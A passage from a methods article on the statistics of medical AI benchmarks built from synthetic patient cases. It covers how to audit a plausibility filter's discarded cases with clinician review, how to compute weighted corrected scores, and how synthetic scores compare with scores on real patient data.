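4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to false medical claims, has 48 items per medical question. It resamples whole questions when measuring how well human and model judges agree. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that calculates clustered and paired intervals.

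Both methods need a reasonable number of seeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true scores and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate worked at all their sample sizes. The clustered formula is probably adequate for 52 seeds, but the Bayesian model would be better for the eight templates in EquityMedQA. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use a related model that also separates the sources of variation in the scores, so it could show how much comes from the seeds.

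No formula can make up for a very small set of seeds. *Instability Floors* (2026) ran each patient description ten times to measure how often clinical AI agents changed their decisions. With 4, 8, 12 and 16 descriptions, the measured rate was 3.9%, 6.2%, 9.4% and 8.7%, respectively. The paper concludes that 16 descriptions give a less volatile estimate than four but may still be too few for a stable one.

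Developers can use the effective sample size to judge in advance how small a difference between models a benchmark could detect. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. Under the same assumptions, a test with 102 independent questions would have that chance only for differences of about nine points or more.

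### Giving the model the seeds as examples

Gemini's accuracy rose less on the semantic variants than on the demographic ones when Asiedu and colleagues put all the labelled seeds in its prompt. They took the overall gain as a sign of greater robustness, and Asiedu adds that developers can use the seeds to close the gap in performance on tropical diseases.

The gain is probably real, but its cause is in doubt. It was measured within seeds, by testing the same queries with and without the examples, so a seed-level test might well confirm it.

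The rival explanation is that Gemini copied answers from the prompt. It could match a demographic variant's symptoms to those of its seed and copy the disease given for that seed, without learning any tropical medicine. The prompt also listed every disease that could be correct, which would help even if no example matched closely. Copying would explain why the semantic variants gained less, since their symptoms differ from the seed's. But new symptoms could also make those queries harder for a model that had learned something general, so the smaller gain is consistent with both explanations.

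Copying can still be useful. A clinic that sees only these diseases could put the same descriptions in its own prompt and might get better diagnoses. But the model might be less accurate for a patient whose disease is not on the list if the examples bias it towards the listed diseases.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by holding out whole diseases. They would divide the 50 diseases into five groups of ten, put the seeds for four groups in the prompt, and test the model on variants of the fifth. Repeating this for each group would test every disease without its own example in the prompt. Much of the gain should remain if the examples teach something general, but it should disappear if the model is copying, and accuracy could even fall below the original level. Holding out individual seeds wouldn't be enough, because 52 seeds cover 50 diseases and another seed for the same disease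 could stay in the prompt. A further test with only the names of all 50 diseases in the prompt would show how much of the gain comes from narrowing the choice to those diseases.

De Silva and colleagues ran tests of this kind in industrial maintenance. On 11 new rules, adding one worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 41.7% to 58.3%, a difference of only about two rules. In a larger experiment, they trained three small models on questions about air handling units, using two methods for each, and tested them on other equipment. Accuracy rose in five of the six cases, and the largest rise was from 44.5% to 61.8%. Examples can therefore help a model with cases that differ from them, although these models trained on a large set of questions, whereas Gemini had only 52 seeds in its prompt.

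## How to audit the filter and its discard pile

Developers who save the discarded candidates can measure a filter's bias by reviewing a sample of them. Quality checks often cover only the cases that passed. For *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a set of model-written questions about Vietnamese traditional medicine, experts reviewed 500 of the 3,190 questions that passed the filter and accepted 94.2% without changes. That suggests few bad questions got through, but a filter that rejected every hard question could produce the same acceptance rate.

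A full audit has six steps:

1. Save every candidate, along with its seed, disease, patient group and the filter's verdict.
2. Divide the kept cases and the discard pile into strata by disease and patient group, and draw a random sample from each stratum.
3. Ask clinicians whether each sampled case is valid, without showing them the verdict.
4. For each stratum, estimate how many valid cases the filter rejected (wrongful discards) and how many invalid ones it accepted (wrongful keeps), with confidence intervals.
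5. Run the tested model on the valid discards.
6. Recompute the score, weighting each reviewed case by the number of candidates it represents.

### Saving and sampling the candidates

If a pipeline replaces each rejected candidate until one passes, the discard pile should include every failed attempt. The records should also count the filter's rejections separately from duplicates and manual removals. Pfohl and colleagues report only the combined total.

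*TAF-MED* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with users who intend to treat themselves, reports what happened to all 550 of its original candidates. GPT-5.2 flagged 193 for review. Researchers and physicians assessed these, and the team then revised 91, replaced 52 and excluded 50. The other 357 needed no correction. An automatic filter that discarded every candidate GPT-5.2 flagged would have removed all 193, including the 91 that the team was able to revise.

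Developers can check the discard pile for bias before any clinician reads it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the web pages that a blocklist of offensive words had removed from a large collection of training text. The researchers grouped these pages by topic and checked whether the blocklist disproportionately removed pages that mentioned minorities or used non-white dialects of English. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), it removed mentions of marginalised groups more often.

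The equivalent for a medical benchmark is a table of acceptance rates by disease, age, sex and place. A low rate for travellers could mean that the filter wrongly rejects cases about them or that the generator writes worse ones, and only a review of the cases can show which.

Stratifying by fifty diseases and four patient groups would make 200 strata in each pile, too many to sample well. It is more practical to stratify by disease and take extra cases from a few groups of special concern. The weights in the last step correct for the extra cases. The sample should also draw on as many seeds as possible, since variants of the same seed tend to share the same fault.

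If nobody saved the discards, an outsider with the seeds and prompts can run the pipeline again and audit the new discard pile. The new pile only approximates the original, and the approximation is worse if the original generator or filter is no longer available.

### The clinicians' review

The reviewers should see kept and discarded cases mixed together in random order. If they know a model rejected a case, they may look harder for something wrong with it.

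Question wording matters as much for clinicians as for the filter. Asking them "Could this be a real patient?" tests validity, while asking "Is this a typical patient?" would repeat the filter's likely mistake. To check the label, reviewers can write down the disease they consider most likely before they see the label, then decide whether the label is the best answer. They also need a "can't tell" option, and at least one reviewer should know the diseases of the relevant region.

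*Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) includes a small review of rejected items. The project produced training questions about medical images, and a model checked them against the captions and text of the source articles. The researchers sampled 20 rejected questions and examined one reason for rejection in each. In three cases the reason was wrong, because the model had flagged the patient's sex, age or medical history as unsupported when the source contained it.

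Three errors in 20 is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 36%. A review of only the accepted questions would have missed them. The reviewers knew that the model had rejected these questions, and a question with one mistaken flag could still have had another fault. Even so, all three errors concerned details about the patient, which are what a demographic rewrite changes.

### Correcting the score of the 1,000 candidates

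In the running example, a complete review of both piles would find the following:

| Kind of candidate | Kept | Discarded | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, valid | 570 | 30 | 5% |
| Atypical, valid | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Invalid | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| All | 690 | 310 | 31% |

The share of rejections that are wrong is easy to confuse with the share of valid candidates that are lost. Of the 310 discards, 130 are valid, so 42% of rejections are wrong. Those 130 are 16% of the 800 valid candidates, so the benchmark has lost 16% of its valid material.

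The next step is to run the tested model on the 130 valid discards and combine the results with those for the 670 valid cases that the filter kept.

| Filter's errors | Right on kept valid cases | Right on discarded valid cases | Right on all valid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the model's | 573 of 670 (85.5%) | 87 of 130 (66.9%) | 660 of 800 (82.5%) |
| Strongly shared with the model's | 609 of 670 (90.9%) | 51 of 130 (39.2%) | 660 of 800 (82.5%) |

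The correction restores the true score in both cases. The developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the filter and the model share blind spots, because the model's score on the valid discards shows whether they do. A score of 39% would be a strong sign that the filter tends to reject questions the model can't solve.

In practice, clinicians will review only a sample. Let *N*<sub>*h*</sub> be the number of candidates in stratum *h* and *n*<sub>*h*</sub> the number reviewed. Each reviewed case then represents *w*<sub>*h*</sub> = *N*<sub>*h*</sub> / *n*<sub>*h*</sub> candidates. If *v*<sub>*h*</sub> of the reviewed cases are valid and the model is right on *r*<sub>*h*</sub> of those, the corrected score is

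*Â* = Σ *w*<sub>*h*</sub> *r*<sub>*h*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*h*</sub> *v*<sub>*h*</sub>

Suppose that clinicians review 100 cases from each pile. A kept case represents 6.9 candidates and a discarded one represents 3.1. An ordinary sample would contain 97 valid kept cases and 42 valid discards. If the model is right on 83 and 28 of these, the corrected score is

(6.9 × 83 + 3.1 × 28) / (6.9 × 97 + 3.1 × 42) = 659.5 / 799.5 = 82.5%

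With shared errors, the counts would be about 88 and 17, which again gives 82.5%. Pooling the reviewed cases without weights would give 79.9% in the first situation and 75.5% in the second, because discards make up half the sample but less than a third of the candidates.

The corrected score applies only to the valid candidates that the generator wrote, not to patients it never wrote. Converting it into a score for a real clinic also requires knowing how common each disease is there.

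### How many cases to review

With 42 valid discards, a score of 67% on them has a margin of error of about 14 points. But valid discards are only 16% of all valid candidates, so this adds just 2.3 points of uncertainty to the corrected score.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the kept pile, where 97 valid cases represent 670. The two samples of 100 give the corrected score a margin of error of about six points. That is small enough to detect the 8.4-point inflation caused by shared errors, but not the three-point inflation caused by independent errors.

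The developer can make much better use of the same 200 reviews by first running the tested model on all 1,000 candidates and comparing its answers with the labels. Suppose the model misses the label in every invalid case. It then matches the label in 660 cases and misses it in 340, of which 117 are in the benchmark and 223 in the discard pile. The main unknown is how many of the 340 misses are model errors and how many come from invalid cases.

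Reviewing 50 of the 117 and 100 of the 223 would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points, if every case where the model matched the label is valid. The other 50 reviews should test that assumption, because a model can match a wrong label by making the same mistake as the generator. If several models were tested, the developer can sort the candidates by how many matched the label.

An estimate for a single stratum needs its own sample. The table shows what reviewing a given number of discards can establish about a large stratum.

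| Discards reviewed | Margin if 42% are valid | Upper limit if none are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 10% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% |

The last column uses the rule of three from drug safety research. If a side effect occurs in none of *n* patients, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups such as age groups.

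If clinicians read 30 discarded cases about travellers and find none valid, up to 10% of that stratum's discards could still be valid. In a stratum with 2,000 discards, that is up to 200 lost cases. The rule assumes independent cases, so we would learn less from 30 variants of one seed than the table indicates.

### PubHealthBench

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually detailed measurements of a filter's quality. The UK Health Security Agency used the filter to build PubHealthBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about British public health advice, from government guidance documents rather than seeds. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote two questions about each relevant passage, producing 15,666 candidates. The older Llama 3 checked them for errors and passed 14,440. Removing withdrawn guidance and balancing the types of document left 8,090 questions.

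Experts reviewed a random sample of 800 questions from the final set and judged 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. In most of these, an option marked wrong was as good as the official answer. GPT-4.5 scored 94.2% on the valid questions in the sample, 71.4% on the ambiguous or invalid ones and 92.9% overall. The flawed questions that the filter kept therefore lowered GPT-4.5's score by about 1.3 points.

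The researchers deliberately chose a filter with high recall and low precision. Recall is the share of invalid questions that the filter catches, and precision is the share of rejected questions that are invalid. They reasoned that a generator can always write more questions, so losing good ones matters little. This holds for the number of questions, but if the lost questions are harder than the ones kept, losing them biases the score.

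In a test on questions from an early version of the pipeline, when errors were more common, the filter flagged 44% of all the questions. About 16% of the questions were invalid, and removing the flagged ones would have reduced the error rate to about 8%. Those figures imply that, out of every 100 questions, the filter caught 11 or 12 of the 16 invalid ones (a recall of roughly 70%) but also rejected more than 30 of the 84 valid ones (nearly 40%). Its precision was therefore about 26%.

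The final pipeline had a better generator, and the filter rejected only 8% of the candidates. Harris and colleagues don't report a review of those 1,226 rejected questions or any model's score on them, so we don't know how much discarding valid questions affected the results, though the effect can't be enormous. Even if every rejected question was valid and GPT-4.5 would have got them all wrong, its accuracy on valid questions would fall from 94.2% to about 86%. Reviewing 100 of the rejected questions could narrow that range considerably.

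### Changing the filter or leaving it out

If every candidate was saved, a developer can also recalculate the score with a different filter, or none. This needs no clinicians and shows how much the result depends on one model's judgment or one prompt. In the earlier comparison of filters, the same model's published score ranged from 66.0% without a filter to 88.0% with a strict one.

Such a range doesn't show which filter is best, and the unfiltered score was the furthest from the true 82.5%. Scoring without a filter is more useful as a check on rankings. If two models swap places when the filter is removed, clinicians should review the cases that caused the swap, since either bad labels or wrongly discarded cases could explain it.

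A second filter can also help to choose cases for review, since at least one filter is wrong wherever the two disagree. But the clinicians' sample must include cases that both filters reject, because the two may make the same mistakes.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a conclusion can depend on which model does the judging. The researchers generated questions from simulated mental health patients and collected chatbots' answers. Three models, one of which had also written some of the answers, judged whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinic, or to get a test or referral. The judges' average kappa was 0.118, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

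Some conclusions reversed when a different model evaluated the same answers. OLMo's evaluations showed that patients who wrote with little detail were told to visit a clinic more often than patients who wrote with a lot, while Qwen's showed that they were told to do so less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

These evaluators were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they judged advice rather than plausibility, so current filters may agree far more often. But a high agreement rate can be misleading for filters of any quality. On tests and referrals, Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict 97.6% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.000 because they answered "no" to almost everything. Similarly, two filters that each accept 95% of candidates will agree on at least 90% of them, even if they reject entirely different cases. Liu and colleagues recommend using several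 evaluators and publishing how well they agree. For filters, the most informative figure would be the overlap between their discard piles.

### Faults that only reading reveals

Repeating an experiment with other models doesn't always expose a problem in the cases themselves. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) gives an example from outside medicine. Language models wrote pairs of Turkish answers, one faithful to a text and one false, and other models had to choose the faithful one. GLM, one of the models choosing, was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on a similar English test.

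The 32-point gap held up under several checks. It appeared with 50 items and again with 500, and Ballı had a reasonable explanation, which was GLM's limited exposure to Turkish. When a different model wrote the answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge.

Then Ballı read the raw items and found that a setting had cut off one generator's answers after five tokens, leaving about two words on average. In 81% of the items, the supposedly false answer was the beginning of a phrase such as "of course", and in 12% it was identical to the correct answer. None of the items was usable. After Ballı fixed the setting, GLM scored 100% and the effect disappeared.

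Every statistical check had made the false result more convincing, because they all examined the judges' decisions rather than the text. Ballı therefore recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each generator, language and prompt before calculating any results. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, while a 10% fault rate requires reading 44 for the same chance. Ballı also advises reporting the average length of the items and the share that are copies or fragments.

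In a medical pipeline, a developer should read the cases both before and after the filter runs. If a software error breaks cases in only one language or patient group, the filter might remove most of them. That group's acceptance rate would then fall, and the developer could mistake the error for a medical judgment.

### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians' judgments are an imperfect standard. Two experts who independently checked 150 PubHealthBench questions agreed on 81%, with a kappa of 0.39. They found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question could contain. Harris and colleagues had a third expert resolve the disagreements. For the final review, pairs of experts checked the first 150 questions and discussed their differences before single reviewers checked the other 650.

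When reviewers disagree about which discarded cases are valid, the corrected score is less certain, but the uncorrected score is no more accurate. The developer can calculate the correction under a generous and a strict reading of "valid". Suppose reviewers disagree about 40 of the 130 valid discards in the worked example, and the model is right on 20 of these. Counting all 40 gives a corrected score of 82.5%, and leaving them out gives 84.2% (640 of 760). Both are below the 85.5% on kept cases, so the filter inflated the score under either reading.

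If the two readings pointed in opposite directions, the experts couldn't determine the filter's effect from these cases. Disputed cases are also worth reviewing separately, since a description that divides specialists may not have a single best answer.

High overall agreement can also hide an important problem. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, used votes from several models to decide which texts to keep. In each of three rounds, medical experts reviewed a 5% sample, and the mistakes they found guided changes to the prompt. The acceptance rate fell from 67.7% to 23.6%, leaving 6,405 of 27,116 texts, and the final filter agreed with the experts 96.4% of the time.

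Few projects check a filter so thoroughly, and the agreement figure is impressive. Wrongful discards and wrongful inclusions still need separate rates, because if the figure applies to the whole collection and every disagreement was a wrongful discard, the filter would have lost about 980 suitable texts, or 13% of all the suitable ones.

### The cost of the review

Asiedu and colleagues paid $500 for about 205 questions. At that rate, two reviews of each of 200 candidates would cost around $1,000. Judging a case and its label carefully probably takes longer than answering a question, so the real cost might be several times higher, but it would still be far below the $26,000 needed to review every model-written query in TRINDS once.

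Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) needed about an hour of unpaid work from each physician on its panel, which limited the panel's size. Limited reviewer time makes careful sampling important, but it is a weak reason to review only the kept cases. A team that can get 200 cases reviewed can draw half of them from the discard pile.

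Replacing the clinicians with another model would be cheaper but risky. One clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version of the *MeditronFO* training data and rejected 10 (16.7%). Two model judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These numbers are small, but a judge that misses half of the errors can't be used to measure how many errors a filter makes.

A model can still make the clinicians' work go further. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains prediction-powered inference, which corrects a model's cheap judgments using a smaller set of human ones:

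corrected share = model's share − average of (model's judgment − human judgment)

Suppose a second model labels 55% of the 310 discards valid. In a random sample of 100 of them, it labels 54 valid and clinicians label 42 valid. The model overestimates the valid share by 12 points in the sample, and subtracting this from 55% gives a corrected estimate of 43%. This correction is unbiased even if the model is poor, but the estimate is more precise than one from the clinicians' sample alone only if the model agrees with clinicians fairly often.

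A simpler approach may work nearly as well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared several ways of using model scores to reduce the number of human ratings. They recommend grouping the items by score, sampling from each group in proportion to its size, and taking a weighted average of the human ratings. With ten score groups, adding the best fixed correction of the kind above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

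Their data were citation checks and preferences between chatbots' answers, not judgments about patients. Still, the method fits a plausibility filter well if the developer has saved the filter's probability of "yes" for each candidate. Concentrating the reviews on cases where the filter was unsure could save more effort, but in these experiments it sometimes increased the error because human judgments also varied where the model was confident. Confident rejections need reviewers too, because a filter might, for example, confidently reject pregnant trans men as implausible.

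### What a benchmark paper should disclose

- The number of candidates, and how many each step removed, repaired or replaced.
- The generator and filter, with their versions, full prompts and thresholds.
- Acceptance rates by seed, disease and patient group.
- The number of kept and discarded cases that clinicians reviewed, how often the clinicians agreed, and the rates of wrongful keeps and wrongful discards with intervals.
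- Each tested model's score on the kept cases, on the valid discards and on both combined with weights.
- The scores and rankings with a different filter and with none.
- The discard pile itself, or a random sample of it if the whole pile can't be released.

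## Whether synthetic scores predict performance on real cases

An audit of the kept and discarded cases covers only what the generator wrote. If the generator never wrote about a traveller with sleeping sickness who has jaundice and sleeps normally, adding back the valid discards won't put that patient in the benchmark. Suppose the generator never produces the kinds of cases that make up 10% of real patients, and the tested model is right about 40% of them. The audit of the 1,000 candidates would still give 82.5%, but the model's accuracy on real patients would be about 78%.

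Researchers test methods for estimating cause and effect mostly on synthetic data. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend this practice in *Position*, but acknowledge that synthetic data can include only what its designers know how to model, so it always leaves out the "unknown unknowns" that only real cases can reveal.

### Comparing scores on synthetic and real cases

The direct test is to run the same models on both sets. The real cases should come from the target population and have the same form of question and the same grading as the synthetic ones. Each kind of claim needs its own comparison:

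- Level: the score on synthetic cases minus the score on real cases.
- Ranking: Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that both sets put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.
- Group difference: the gap between two groups of patients on the synthetic cases minus the gap on the real ones.

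Synthetic data can match the overall average and still miss differences between groups. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, review the use of language models to answer surveys in place of people. In one example, two equally large groups have true averages of 30% and 70%, and the synthetic data give 50% for both. The overall average is right, but the synthetic data don't show the 40-point difference between the groups. The same arithmetic applies to a model's accuracy on two groups of cases.

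In another of their examples, the synthetic data have the wrong mix of groups and also overstate the average in each group. The two errors nearly cancel, so the overall figure is 52% when the true figure is 50%. Correcting only the mix raises it to 60%. Reweighting a benchmark to match real disease frequencies could therefore move its score further from the score on real cases, because the wrong mix had been offsetting the other error.

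The set of real cases must also be large enough. With 100 real cases, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too wide to show that a benchmark score of 85.5% is too high. With 400 cases, the margin is about 4 points. Generating more synthetic cases doesn't help and can make the wrong score look more certain. Hou and Wang calculate that when the true figure is 45% and the generator's is 50%, a nominal 95% interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 generated answers, but only 11% of the time with 1,000.

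*LiveMedBench*, which uses real cases, shows why the task has to be the same. It sets four models' scores beside their scores on HealthBench, the benchmark of health conversations:

| Tested model | HealthBench | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 5.1% |

Claude moves from third place to first, so two of the six pairs change order and τ is 0.33. But the questions and grading criteria also differ, and four models are very few for a ranking. The earlier comparison of exam questions with matched hospital notes, in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 changed places, was closer to the right design because the notes required the same medical knowledge as the questions.

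### Looking real and measuring the same thing

Developers of simulated patients often check whether people can distinguish them from real ones. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and chatbots, then built a simulator that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right only 55% of the time.

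Matos and colleagues then used five simulated personalities and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four models judged urgency. The patient's communication style could change the outcome significantly. So a chatbot's score depends on which personalities the developer includes and in what proportions, even if each conversation sounds real. The 55% compares only how conversations with simulated and real patients look. Testing whether the simulator predicts a chatbot's accuracy also requires scoring the chatbot on real conversations.

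*The Average Patient* (2026) gives an example of how simulated patients can be convincing but make a poor test. Its researchers had 17 models fill in questionnaires as patients, then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. On the PHQ-9 (the PHQ-8 plus a question about self-harm and thoughts of death) and a similar questionnaire for anxiety, the models reported every symptom, excluding the self-harm question, in at least 99% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real respondents with the same totals.

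Human imitators matched injured students more closely than the models did. In another experiment, researchers offered uninjured students a tuition discount for feigning an injury. On a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. Only 39 students feigned an injury, but the difference is large.

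If simulated patients have almost every symptom, a test can't distinguish a careful assessor from one that always answers yes. The researchers put simulated depressed patients through a scripted interview, and a language model rated their symptoms from the transcripts. Some patients had received a real person's symptom profile, and they lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. The ratings matched these profiles for 96% to 98% of symptoms, whereas an assessor that always answered yes would have matched 81%. The patients who had received only a severity, such as "moderate", had almost every symptom, so the test couldn't make this distinction with them.

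The same shortcut made the assessor look worse at judging severity. The assessor put 42% to 61% of the simulated patients with real profiles in the right severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those without. Much of that gap arose because the patients without real profiles often didn't match their assigned severity. On the questionnaires, models told to be mildly depressed had a median total of 12, which is in the moderate band. Even the higher figures don't measure performance on real patients, because a model still put the real profiles into words, and the interviews recovered only half to two thirds of the profiles' variation.

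Poinsot and colleagues tested directly whether a realism check selects better data. They used RealCause, a program that learns from a dataset and generates similar data with a known treatment effect. For each of 100 versions of a dataset, they trained the program 20 times and ran statistical tests comparing the generated treatments and outcomes with the originals. A run passed if at least 70% of the tests showed no significant difference. They compared the error in the treatment effect among the runs that passed with the error among all 20.

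The difference was significant for only 1 of the 100 versions, which could easily be due to chance. With at most 20 runs per version, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Poor realism often accompanied large errors, but good realism didn't guarantee small ones. A realism check is therefore more useful for rejecting bad data than for confirming that data is good, and a plausibility filter probably has the same limitation.

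Other checks on simulated patients have similar limits:

- *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses real records from general practice, but a model speaks for the patients. Two senior physicians read 32 of the conversations and judged, among other things, whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line.
- *MedRoundsQA* (2026) changed the model that plays the patient and found that GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy stayed between 29% and 31% on 100 cases. The choice among those three simulators hardly mattered, but all three could differ from real patients in the same way.
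- *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) based its virtual patients on simulated consultations, so even a perfect copy would resemble a practice consultation rather than a real one.

### Comparisons between synthetic texts

Some widely relevant experiments, including the retelling experiment described earlier, involve no real patients. In that experiment, Singh and colleagues measured how much a change of voice can lower a score. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% on exam cases in the clinical voice, 54.6% when the patient spoke under financial strain, and 53.1% when family and tradition shaped the account. The overall drop was 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0).

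One patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, has no hallucinations. In the version written in a voice shaped by tradition, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's version. The average drop in score from the clinical version to the patient's version shrank by about half, from 9.8 to 4.7 points, when each model rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case before answering. This average covers the 11 models that could do the rewriting.

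These results suggest that exam-style cases overstate how well such models would handle patients' own words, but they can't establish by how much. The generator also sampled more randomly for the patient voices than for the clinical one, so voice may not explain the whole drop. Three physicians rated the realism of the three voices at 4.89, 4.64 and 4.19 out of 5, though they agreed poorly with one another. All the tested models were small, with 24 billion parameters or fewer.

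In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DyReMe from three existing datasets, in an attempt to make Chinese diagnostic questions more like real consultations. A generator adds a false health rumour to each question, along with a distraction such as the patient's own wrong diagnosis. It then rewrites the question in an imagined person's way of speaking. It leaves out other details about the person, because something like working as a miner could change the most likely disease. A model checks the result, and another revises it until it passes.

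The table compares DyReMe with two earlier methods of rewriting the same questions, Self-Evolving and DyVal2. Accuracy here is the average of three figures: how often the right disease is the model's first answer, among its first three, and among its first five.

| Tested model | Original datasets | Self-Evolving | DyVal2 | DyReMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
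| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8% | 70.3% | 66.6% | 62.4% |

The order of these three models barely changes, but DeepSeek-V3's score varies by almost eight points depending on the method. Zhang and colleagues interpret DyReMe's lower scores as a sign that models are less ready for real practice than static tests suggest. They may be right, but some of the drop is by design, because the checking model also requires each question to be challenging.

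One of the original datasets, Dxy, comes from real consultations, and all three models scored higher on it (73.5% to 77.0%) than on DyReMe. This shows that a lower score isn't evidence of greater realism. Dxy is small and probably has a different mix of diseases, so the gap doesn't show that DyReMe is too hard.

The seeds and the rewrites in TRINDS both describe invented people, so comparing Gemini's accuracy on them can't show how well it would diagnose real patients in a clinic.

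### Collecting real cases

LiveMedBench contains 2,756 cases that people have posted in four online medical communities since January 2023, each with a reply from a verified physician. A language model turns each reply into grading criteria, and the score is the share of available points earned. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, at 39.2%. Thirty-two models scored lower, by up to four points, on cases that appeared after their training data ended. This could be because earlier cases leaked into the training data, because the later cases required new medical knowledge, or because they were harder.

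The benchmark has no synthetic version of its cases, so it can't show how much a synthetic score would differ from the score on real cases. It could, however, supply the real cases for that comparison.

A filter can also bias a benchmark built from real cases. In LiveMedBench, a language model discards a case unless the patient has supplied more than half of the information needed to answer the question. It also discards a case if published evidence contradicts any part of the physician's advice. The first rule removes patients who describe their problems vaguely, and the second could remove unusual patients for whom the standard advice was wrong. A developer should save and audit these discarded cases too.

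Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, collected a smaller set from a live medical chatbot. People typed 4,271 inputs in three and a half months. The researchers removed duplicates and non-English text, had GPT-4 pick out the medical questions, and had a person check its selections, which left 1,298. GPT-4 judged only whether each input contained a medical question, which is safer than judging whether the patient seems plausible.

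Merging similar questions then reduced the set to 1,077. Merging makes a set more varied, but it undercounts the questions people ask most often. To estimate average performance, a developer should keep the repeats or record how many queries each remaining question represents.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer might have 1,000 real queries but only enough money for clinicians to diagnose 100 of them. Prediction-powered inference can combine those 100 expert labels with cheap labels for the other 900.

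Let *Y* be 1 if the tested model is right according to the clinicians and 0 if not. Let *f* be the same verdict from a cheap source, such as another language model's diagnosis. The *n* expert-labelled cases have both, and the other *M* cases have only *f*. The estimated accuracy is

*Â* = λ × (average of *f* over the *M* cases) + (average of *Y* − λ*f* over the *n* cases)

where λ is the weight given to the cheap verdicts. A λ of 1 gives the same correction as for the discards. For example, if the tested model scores 82% on the 900 cases, and the cheap labels prove ten points too generous on the 100 expert-labelled cases, the corrected estimate is 72%.

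As before, the estimate is unbiased even if the cheap labels are poor, on these conditions:

- The expert-labelled cases and the others are random samples from the same target population.
- The clinicians' labels are right.
- The developer didn't use the 100 expert labels to tune the cheap source.

The 900 cases must be real too. If the developer replaced them with synthetic ones, the formula would correct the errors in the cheap labels but would not correct for the generator's mix of patients.

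Hou and Wang calculate how much precision the cheap labels add when *f* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.6, with 100 expert-labelled and 900 other cases. With the best weight, 0.90, the variance falls by 32.4%, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 148 expert-labelled cases. The margin of error shrinks from 9.8 points to 8.1. Adding more unlabelled cases would hardly improve on this, because the effective number of expert-labelled cases can't exceed

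*n* / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. For a ρ of 0.6, that limit is 156. LiveMedBench's automatic grader had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, which would make 100 expert-graded cases worth 141 at most.

A synthetic benchmark can also supply *f*. If a model is right on 90% of typical synthetic cases and 60% of atypical ones, the developer can assign 0.9 to each typical real query and 0.6 to each atypical one. But those figures are weak predictors of whether the model will get any single query right. Even if they were exactly right for real patients, a quarter of whom were atypical, 100 expert-labelled cases combined with *f* would give an estimate only about as precise as 113 labelled cases alone.

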